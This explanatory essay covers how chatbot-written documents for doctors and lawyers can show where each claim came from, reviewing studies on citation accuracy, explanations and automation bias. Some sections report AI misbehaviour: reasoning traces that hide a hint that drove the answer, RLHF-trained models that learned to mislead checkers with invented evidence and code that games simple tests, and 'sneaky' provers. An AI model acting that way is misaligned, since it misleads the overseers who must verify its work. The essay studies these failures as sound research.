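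The model should label its inference plainly, for example as "chatbot's suggestion", and list the facts it relies on. It should not cite a source for the inference if the source supports only one of those facts. A drug reference can show that ibuprofen sometimes causes stomach bleeding, but it can't show that this patient is bleeding, so the two claims need separate lines.

Five statements about the 61-year-old could look like this:

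| Statement | Origin | What the document prints beside it | How the doctor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless on stairs, swollen ankles, about three weeks | Patient's words | "Puffed on the stairs and my ankles are up, about three weeks now" | Ask the patient |
| Takes ibuprofen most days | Patient's words | Asked about painkillers; answered "ibuprofen, most days" | Ask the patient or look at the packet |
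| Haemoglobin is 102 g/L, below the laboratory's range | Supplied document | Photo of the blood test, third line, no date visible | Look at the photo, then find the result in the laboratory's record |
| Amlodipine can make ankles swell, more often at higher doses | Published source | US prescribing information, section 6.1: swelling in 3.0% of patients on 5 mg, 10.8% on 10 mg and 0.6% on a placebo | Read the passage and ask for the dose |
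| Ibuprofen may have caused slow bleeding that lowered the haemoglobin | Chatbot's inference | "Chatbot's suggestion, from the ibuprofen and the blood test. The patient has not looked for black stools." | Judge it independently and decide on tests |

The passage about amlodipine comes from a good source. It makes the drug a more plausible cause of this patient's swelling if the patient takes 10 mg than if they take 5 mg, but it doesn't show what caused the swelling.

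### How long checking takes

Suppose the document contains 25 statements. If the doctor needs 40 seconds to find the source of each one and compare the two, checking them all takes

25 × 40 = 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes,

which is longer than a 15-minute appointment. If the source is beside the statement and each comparison takes eight seconds, it takes

25 × 8 = 200 seconds, or just over 3 minutes.

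Both times are assumptions. In *HoT* (2025), students needed 47 to 62 seconds to check a model's answer, but each answer was a chain of arithmetic or reading steps. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write notes from clinical conversations, reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. Eight seconds is probably realistic only when the doctor compares two short texts side by side or asks the patient a quick question.

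Even three minutes is a fifth of the appointment, so the doctor has to choose what to check. A check pays when

c < p × L × d

where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the statement is wrong, L is the loss the doctor would avoid by catching the error, and d is the chance that the check finds it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that "ibuprofen, most days" is wrong, and that acting on the mistake would waste the whole appointment, or 900 seconds. If the check would find the mistake 80% of the time, it is worth

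0.1 × 900 × 0.8 = 72 seconds,

so the doctor should make it whether it takes eight seconds or 40. A mistake about whether the swelling gets worse in the evening might waste only two minutes. With the same chances, that check is worth 9.6 seconds, so it pays at eight seconds but not at 40. Good provenance therefore lets the doctor check minor facts that would otherwise not be worth the time.

Nobody can put exact numbers on most of these quantities, and a missed stomach bleed does far more harm than a wasted appointment. But the rule still helps set the order of checks. The doctor should start with facts that would change the decision and can skip any that wouldn't, however doubtful they are. One check can also cover several statements, since the ibuprofen packet shows both the drug and the strength of the tablets.

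The chance of finding an error is easy to overestimate. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the company's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If all of the software's findings were real, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the faulty notes. At that rate, the ibuprofen check justifies spending only 22.5 seconds, so a 40-second search takes too long. The company has a reason to make its software look good, and human reviewers have done much better elsewhere. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who heard the conversation, or can replay it, know what the note should contain. A family doctor did not see the patient's chat but can ask the patient about it.

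### How reliable AI citations are

A reference saves time only if it supports the statement. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with SourceCheckup, a system that splits a model's answer into separate statements and compares each with the source the model gave for it. They ran seven models on 800 common medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

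Between 50% and 90% of the models' medical answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some were contradicted by them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These figures measure how often a doctor who opened the source would have failed to find support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. The system that checked the sources can also make mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), it agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time.

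Recent models are better at finding real pages than at citing them correctly. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on various research questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. That last range may be too low. An AI judge made the decisions, and the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

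More searching made the citations worse. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as web searches, the sources supported 79% of its claims. With up to 150 calls, they supported 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80% to 58%. A handoff document needs only a few published facts, such as how often a drug causes swelling, so the chatbot can look up each one separately instead of surveying the literature.

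Dead links are easier to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) estimates that 3% to 13% of the web addresses models cited had never existed, based on links that didn't open and had no copy in the Internet Archive. Medicine was among the worst fields, with the share of links that didn't open ranging from 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers gave three models a small program for testing links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%.

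Copying the source passage word for word is probably the best way to support a claim. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through research systems in which several AI agents pass information to each other. About 4% to 6% of copied passages had errors, usually because they left out necessary context. In one system, 62% of the sentences that an agent wrote by combining several documents had a mistake in the content or the citation. Summaries of a single document mostly had far fewer mistakes. These figures come from an AI judge whose verdicts exactly matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

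Software can also confirm a quotation by searching the source for the exact words. Searching for a number is much less useful. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A check that looked only for the same value in the source accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that had the wrong source or no source. The number 10 appears many times in a drug's prescribing information, so finding it there doesn't confirm a 10% risk of swelling.

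### Invented cases in court filings

Courts can penalize false citations. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of cases like this one, which had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026).

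Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. The numbers appear to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The latest count will rise, since the quarter has more than a month left and he may find older cases later. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI, and doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

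The remaining mistakes are harder to catch. A free lookup tool can show whether a case exists, but Hicks points out that only a careful reading shows whether it supports the argument. A real case may also have been overturned, which lawyers usually check with a paid service. If a client's document has to cite cases at all, it should quote the sentence the chatbot relied on and give its location, so the lawyer can start reading there.

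### What links do for the person checking

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians from the United States and the Netherlands described looking at which sources a model had cited to judge its answers, and said the references gave them a sense of security. But even a respected source offers little security if it doesn't contain the claim.

Markings can make this worse. *HoT* had models highlight the facts in a question and the matching facts in the answer, then asked 63 students to judge whether answers were right, with or without the highlights.

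| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers that students judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers that students judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

With highlights, the students worked about a quarter faster but accepted many more wrong answers. They caught about the same number of wrong answers per minute with or without them. The researchers argue that highlights can still improve overall accuracy, since models are usually right. By their figures, this happens when more than about 75% of answers are correct. But a doctor checking a document is looking for the wrong statements, which the highlights made harder to spot.

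Links to evidence have worked better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 90 people each. Participants read claims about visitors to a website, such as the share who abandoned their shopping carts. Some could move the cursor over a figure to see the steps and results behind it, while others saw computer code or no explanation. In the first experiment, every claim was correct, and people with the links rated the claims more accurate than people with no explanation did. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people with the links rated those less accurate than either other group did.

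These ratings measure how accurate the claims seemed to people, not how many errors people would catch in a real document. Law and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which clickable sources led people to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, especially when the display highlighted inconsistencies.

The difference may come from what readers could see. The highlights in *HoT* showed which facts the model had used, but a model can use the right facts and still reach the wrong answer. A link to the evidence can help the reader spot a contradiction. So quoting "ibuprofen, most days" should help a doctor more than highlighting "ibuprofen" in colour.

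The evidence also has to be short. In a study of eight people in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants found long source passages hard to interpret, even when they contained nothing unnecessary. Participants also often resorted to keyword searches when the source passage was missing or inadequate.

Providing sources may not save busy experts time. Physicians in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* answered questions about patients' records with and without AI summaries they could verify. The summaries saved no significant time, and some physicians ignored them altogether after noticing small inaccuracies. Yet all the physicians said they would probably use the tool in practice, and 87.5% thought it would make them faster.

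### Checking fact by fact, and finding what is missing

Lawyers face a harder version of this task with depositions, transcripts of pretrial witness testimony that can run to hundreds of pages. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) built a prototype that extracts the key facts from a transcript and records the page and line of each. It marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the AI summary, and a lawyer can click on a fact to see the testimony.

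In one example, the summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but doesn't mention life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who only searched for the number would have missed the problem.

Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype with lawyers. They cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in AI summaries and reduced their editing time, but neither result shows that the experts caught more errors.

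Still, the prototype can reveal omissions, which ordinary citations can't do because a missing statement has no citation. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found missing information to be the main problem with AI summaries of medical notes, and warns that it is harder to detect than invented information. For a handoff document, software could show the patient every fact they typed and mark the ones the document leaves out. The patient could then add back, for example, a fall last month that the chatbot had left out as irrelevant.

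Such a list would contain false alarms. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags sentences a medical summary may have wrongly left out. Clinicians independently highlighted 52% of the flagged sentences as important, but only three clinicians took part, all co-authors, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The software also can't flag a fact the patient never typed, so the document needs the "not asked" label too.

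### What to record about the document itself

The doctor also needs to know how the document came about. A few lines at the end of the page are enough:

- **Written by:** the chatbot's name and exact version, with web search on or off
- **Date:** 2 December 2026, 9.40 p.m.
- **Based on:** one conversation and one photo
- **The patient's first message:** "I'm sure it's just my blood pressure pills making my ankles swell, isn't it?"
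- **Changes since then:** the patient removed one line from the list of medicines

The exact version matters because models from the same company can differ widely. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, sources supported 77% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 but only 54% of those by its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The app should fill in the version, since a model can't always report its own correctly.

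The document includes the user's first message because a leading question can slant the chatbot's answer. The chatbot's later questions can appear next to the user's answers. In a legal dispute, the user should ask a lawyer before including the questions they asked the chatbot.

From the line about changes, the doctor can see that the list of medicines is incomplete, but not which one the patient removed. An app can record edits only until the patient exports the text. After that, the patient has to write any changes on the page, so the document should leave room for them.

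### Which markings survive a printout?

Health systems can already record electronically where data came from. The standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format that many hospitals and apps use to exchange health data. FHIR includes a type of record called Provenance, which links a piece of data to the person or system that produced it, the time, the material they used and an optional digital signature. HL7 also has codes that mark data as reported by a patient or asserted by an AI system. A chatbot that sent its document straight to the clinic's records could label the ibuprofen and the theory about bleeding differently.

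A printout loses all of this because the labels are in the data, not the visible text. Content Credentials is a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin to images and PDFs, but the signature is also lost when the patient prints the PDF or pastes its text into an email.

A text watermark such as Google's SynthID can survive copying and pasting because it is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. But a detector needs a fairly long passage, and paraphrasing weakens the pattern. A list of medicines and doses is hard to watermark because it gives the model almost no choice of words. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model had written the text, and the doctor needs to know where each fact came from.

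A printed QR code could lead to a stored copy with all the links intact. Some clinics won't want to open an unknown link on their computers, though, and the stored copy is one more record that an opponent in a lawsuit could try to get.

When a patient will carry the page, the reliable way to show where each statement came from is to put a plain label beside it, such as "patient's words" or "chatbot's suggestion." These labels stay with the statements when someone prints, scans or hand-copies the page. If the clinic enters the document in its records, staff or software can convert the labels into FHIR codes.

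## Is the model's reasoning worth the expert's time?

A doctor who sees the label "chatbot's suggestion" knows that ibuprofen may not explain the low haemoglobin, but the label doesn't help the doctor judge whether the suggestion is sound. The model's reasoning could help, if the doctor has time to read it and can check it.

### Three things people call reasoning

Many current models write a long series of notes, called the raw trace, before they answer. For the 61-year-old with swollen ankles, the trace might start with heart failure, move to amlodipine as the more likely cause, then return to heart failure because of the breathlessness.

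Some providers hide the trace and show a model-written summary instead. The summary is easier to read, but it can leave out the step that mattered.

A user can also ask the chatbot to explain its answer. The model then writes an argument for a reader, and that argument may have little in common with the trace.

What users can see depends on the product. OpenAI has hidden the raw traces of its reasoning models since it released the first one in 2024, and shows ChatGPT users a summary. In May 2025, Anthropic began to summarise Claude's longer traces, and Google replaced Gemini's full traces with summaries. DeepSeek's chatbot shows its trace, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computer can read everything it writes. Most patients can therefore bring a summary or an argument to an appointment, but not a raw trace.

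### Does the trace report what led to the answer?

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it. The faithfulness rate is

answers that switched to the hint and whose trace acknowledges it / all answers that switched to the hint

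*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study of how often models acknowledge, in their reasoning, a hint that influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025.

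These higher figures don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and DeepSeek may have updated the model.

The rate also depends heavily on the scoring method. One kind of hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer. The rate was 53.9% when a model judged whether the trace had relied on the professor's view, and 97.3% when software first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes". Many traces probably mentioned the professor without making clear that the professor's view had settled the answer.

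How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% for a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A patient's chat is more likely to contain influences like the professor or the earlier conversation than a stolen answer key. The patient may type "my sister's a nurse and she thinks it's my pills", or the chatbot may draw on what it wrote last week. So a trace could be particularly unreliable about the influences a doctor would most want to know about.

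By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A patient who prints only the answer will therefore usually leave out any mention of the hint. If the patient also prints their first message, the doctor can see the hint whether or not the trace is faithful.

Young did not test the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it remains unclear how faithful their newest versions are. An exam question with a planted hint is also an artificial test. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful traces without any hints. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, giving a different argument each time. Reasoning models were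 more faithful than others on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

### Why a checkable argument doesn't have to be faithful

Suppose the chatbot lists amlodipine first because the patient suggested it. When asked why, it cites the rates of ankle swelling in the prescribing information. That isn't how it reached its answer, but the doctor can still check the figures and the patient's dose.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an account of how a model reasoned from a legible solution, which a reader can verify however the model found it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further, calling an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning "largely irrelevant" when a person has to decide whether to accept an AI's advice.

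That goes too far for a handoff document. A model that favours amlodipine as the cause because the patient did may leave out the facts that point to a heart problem. The doctor could confirm every statement in its argument and still get a one-sided picture.

A faithful trace can also be unreadable. In Young's test, the typical trace ran from 827 tokens for the briefest model to 3,818 for the longest. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, the longer one takes

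3,818 × 0.75 / 240 = 12 minutes

to read, and it answers a single multiple-choice question. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures two other obstacles besides length: repetition and backtracking. A faithful trace has to include the ideas the model abandoned, and a doctor who skims it may mistake one of them for the conclusion.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

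Fok and Weld reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and an explanation, looking for cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of the 29 experiments they list, the explanation did not let people verify the advice. Most of these explanations showed which features had influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending. None of the 24 experiments showed a clear benefit from the explanation. In the other five, people could use the explanation to check the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five.

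Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, so the split may look cleaner than it is. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) supports their argument. It reports five studies in which a total of 731 people had to choose the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

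On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's route was highlighted on the maze. On smaller mazes the highlighting made no clear difference, probably because people could solve those almost as easily as they could check the route. A route written out as "left, up, right" was no better than no explanation, even though it contained the same information. In a small follow-up with 15 people, the route turned blue wherever it passed through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. People were also more careful when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

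So people seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as a doctor with 15 minutes has to. An explanation helps if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out. But every wrong route in these mazes went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake, while a wrong argument about swollen ankles may contain no visible mistake.

#### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

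*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether difficult claims were true. Some had no help, and others saw a GPT-3.5 explanation, passages from Wikipedia, or both. Another group saw GPT-3.5 arguments for and against the claim.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
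|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. Adding the passages didn't clearly solve the problem, although people took the time to read them. People spent about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages.

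The arguments for and against protected people from wrong answers but made them doubt right ones. If the AI is right with probability p, the two formats give the same overall accuracy when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.6. On these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time. A doctor might still prefer it, because wrongly accepting a harmless explanation for breathlessness can cost far more than an unnecessary test. The doctor also knows much more than these workers, who often just chose the side that sounded more convincing.

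The model sometimes invented a fact to support the wrong side. It claimed that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins when he ranked fifth. A chatbot that has to argue for every diagnosis could do the same, so it needs to be allowed to write "none" when it has no evidence for a diagnosis.

Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with its reasoning. When the reasoning contained a contradiction, 69% of people reported an error, compared with 66% when it contained an invented detail and 39% when it was missing a step. When the reasoning had no error, 16% still reported one. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors, though they didn't report trusting the AI more. Moral judgements have no agreed right answer, so people may be better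 at finding gaps in a medical argument. Still, a smooth argument gives readers no reason to look for omissions, which are also the main weakness of AI-written handoff notes.

#### Breaking the argument into steps

Layout can make false steps easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues gave 125 US students ten AI solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The others could step through each solution as highlighted text, simple code, or a diagram that linked each number to the next calculation.

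Students found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with the diagram and 66.1% with ordinary text. This is better evidence than how often they judged solutions correctly, which was 73.5% of the time with text and 80.6% to 85.6% with the interactive formats. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked all of them wrong would have scored 90%. Students took about a minute per problem with every format.

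These students knew they were looking for errors and could recalculate each step, but few steps in a diagnosis can be recalculated. A printed page also can't have buttons, but it can show each step on its own line.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. Each radiologist was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

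Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who read its list of suggested diagnoses. The list did not clearly improve accuracy over working alone. When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists with the list still gave it as their diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% for those with the argument.

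This is good evidence that an argument can help a doctor, but we can infer little from it about raw traces. GPT-4 wrote these arguments for a reader. They averaged 189 words, slightly shorter than the lists, and take less than a minute to read.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote an argument (80%) than when it put one diagnosis at the top of a list (65%), so the wrong suggestions came from different cases. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. It was no longer significant when they kept only cases where GPT-4 had been right in every format or wrong in every format, though this removed many cases where advice could make a difference. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and GPT-4 is now out of date.

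Doctors may not choose the format that helps them most. The radiologists found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, and the doctors who cut the justifications from g-AMIE's notes didn't improve the notes' ratings.

### Can developers train models to be checkable?

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed in 2024 that training can make reasoning harder to check. They rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems. The model solved more problems, but it began solving each one in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

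The researchers then tried a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fool the verifier. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

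A perfect result would be complete, meaning that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. It would also be sound, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however convincing. In practice, a result can only approximate both properties.

After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as before any training. The model solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

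A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and a separate "translator" turns the finished solution into a form that is easier to verify. Because the solver doesn't change, its accuracy doesn't fall. Similarly, one model could work on a patient's case and another could write the handoff document for the doctor. But the researchers have yet to measure how much the translations help people. The original game also relied on problems with known answers, and a known answer is much harder to get for a patient with several possible illnesses.

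Training on human approval can have the opposite effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. In their study, 35 people checked answers about long texts, with three minutes per answer, and ten students checked computer programs, with ten minutes per program.

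Training the models made people approve more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On the reading questions, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after. On the programs, that share rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

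This result shows why a patient's approval is a poor signal for training a model to write handoff documents. The patient can tell whether the argument about a stomach bleed sounds convincing, but usually can't tell whether it is right. The models were small and are now out of date, so the result doesn't show how misleading current chatbots are.

### A long trace or a short table?

For the 61-year-old, the evidence that a trace might spread over several pages fits into a short table, similar to the evidence for and against each diagnosis in PreA's reports:

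| Possible explanation | Facts for it | Facts against it | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine | It can make ankles swell | It would not explain the low haemoglobin | Dose; when the patient started it |
| Fluid retention from ibuprofen | "Ibuprofen, most days" | It would not usually explain the low haemoglobin | Daily dose; when the patient started it |
| Slow bleeding from ibuprofen | "Ibuprofen, most days"; haemoglobin 102 g/L; low haemoglobin can cause breathlessness | It would not usually explain the swelling | Date of the blood test; colour of the stools |
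| Heart failure | Breathless on stairs; swollen ankles | None recorded | Breathlessness when lying flat; natriuretic peptides |
| Other causes | The chatbot did not look for any | | |

The table has no room for a persuasive story, and its last column shows gaps that readers tend to miss in a continuous argument. Nobody appears to have tested with doctors how a table like this compares to a trace.

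In discussing the radiology experiment, Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete and discourage doctors from considering others. The first four rows here leave out kidney disease, which can cause both swollen ankles and low haemoglobin, and which ibuprofen can worsen. The last row is meant to remind the doctor that the list is incomplete, but one line may not be enough.

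If a quick question or comparison takes about eight seconds, as assumed earlier, a doctor can make seven checks in

7 × 8 = 56 seconds

The doctor could compare the haemoglobin value with the photo, read the amlodipine dose on the packet, and ask when the patient started taking it. The other four questions are how much ibuprofen the patient takes, when they started taking it, whether the breathlessness is worse when lying flat, and whether they have now looked for black stools. Reading the table takes about another 30 seconds.

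The date of the blood test may take longer to find, and iron stores and natriuretic peptides need new tests.

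## Does giving a conclusion help the expert or mislead them?

A document about the 61-year-old could open with "The swelling is probably due to amlodipine", end with that sentence, or leave it out. The same choice arises with a client's legal theory or a statement that a deck beam "passes".

Putting the conclusion first saves time, because the doctor sees it at once and knows which facts to test. If it comes last, the doctor can form an opinion before reading it. Leaving it out keeps a wrong conclusion off the page, but the doctor might miss a possibility they hadn't thought of.

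Many doctors want the AI's conclusion. In the PreA trial, 72 of the 111 specialists found the chatbot useful for their decisions (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Among those 72 specialists, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions and 56 its history-taking. But the radiologists who diagnosed cases with GPT-4's help couldn't tell which format helped them most, so the fact that doctors like a format is weak evidence that it helps them.

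### When the conclusion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

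Physicians who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, and only three had errors. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap in the three faulty cases was about

14 × 6 / 3 = 28 points

Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been even larger. But every physician had access to some AI advice, so part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice.

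Doctors can also miss errors when checking is their whole task. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Others changed the wording but left the error in. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one doctor corrected all four and that doctors missed two-thirds of them on average.

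Two of the faulty drafts missed an emergency. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the second error. They all had the facts they needed, since the child had textbook signs, but a plausible draft may have discouraged them from reconsidering those facts. The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts also made doctors less vigilant. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have recognised the emergencies without one.

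A draft can influence doctors and still improve their work. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. When they had an AI draft they could edit directly, they changed only 34 of the 144. One surgeon normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair but left in the draft's advice of one week, because it was "not completely wrong". Yet colleagues who didn't know which answers had started as drafts rated those answers more accurate and complete. They judged seven of them harmful, compared with 14 of the answers surgeons wrote from scratch.

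Experience only partly protects experts from being misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

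The nearest parallel to a printed handoff document may be the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print their own diagnosis on the same sheet as the tracing. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians usually overruled the machine, but they accepted the mistake in a quarter of the cases, even though the tracing was on the same page. In 10% of the cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

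Explaining a bad conclusion doesn't necessarily stop it from misleading the expert. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older experiment in which clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased model were 61.7% accurate. When explanations were added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Before or after the doctor's own opinion

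*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for putting the conclusion first. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as medical websites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

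Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis second, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The trial was too small to reliably detect a three-point difference, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

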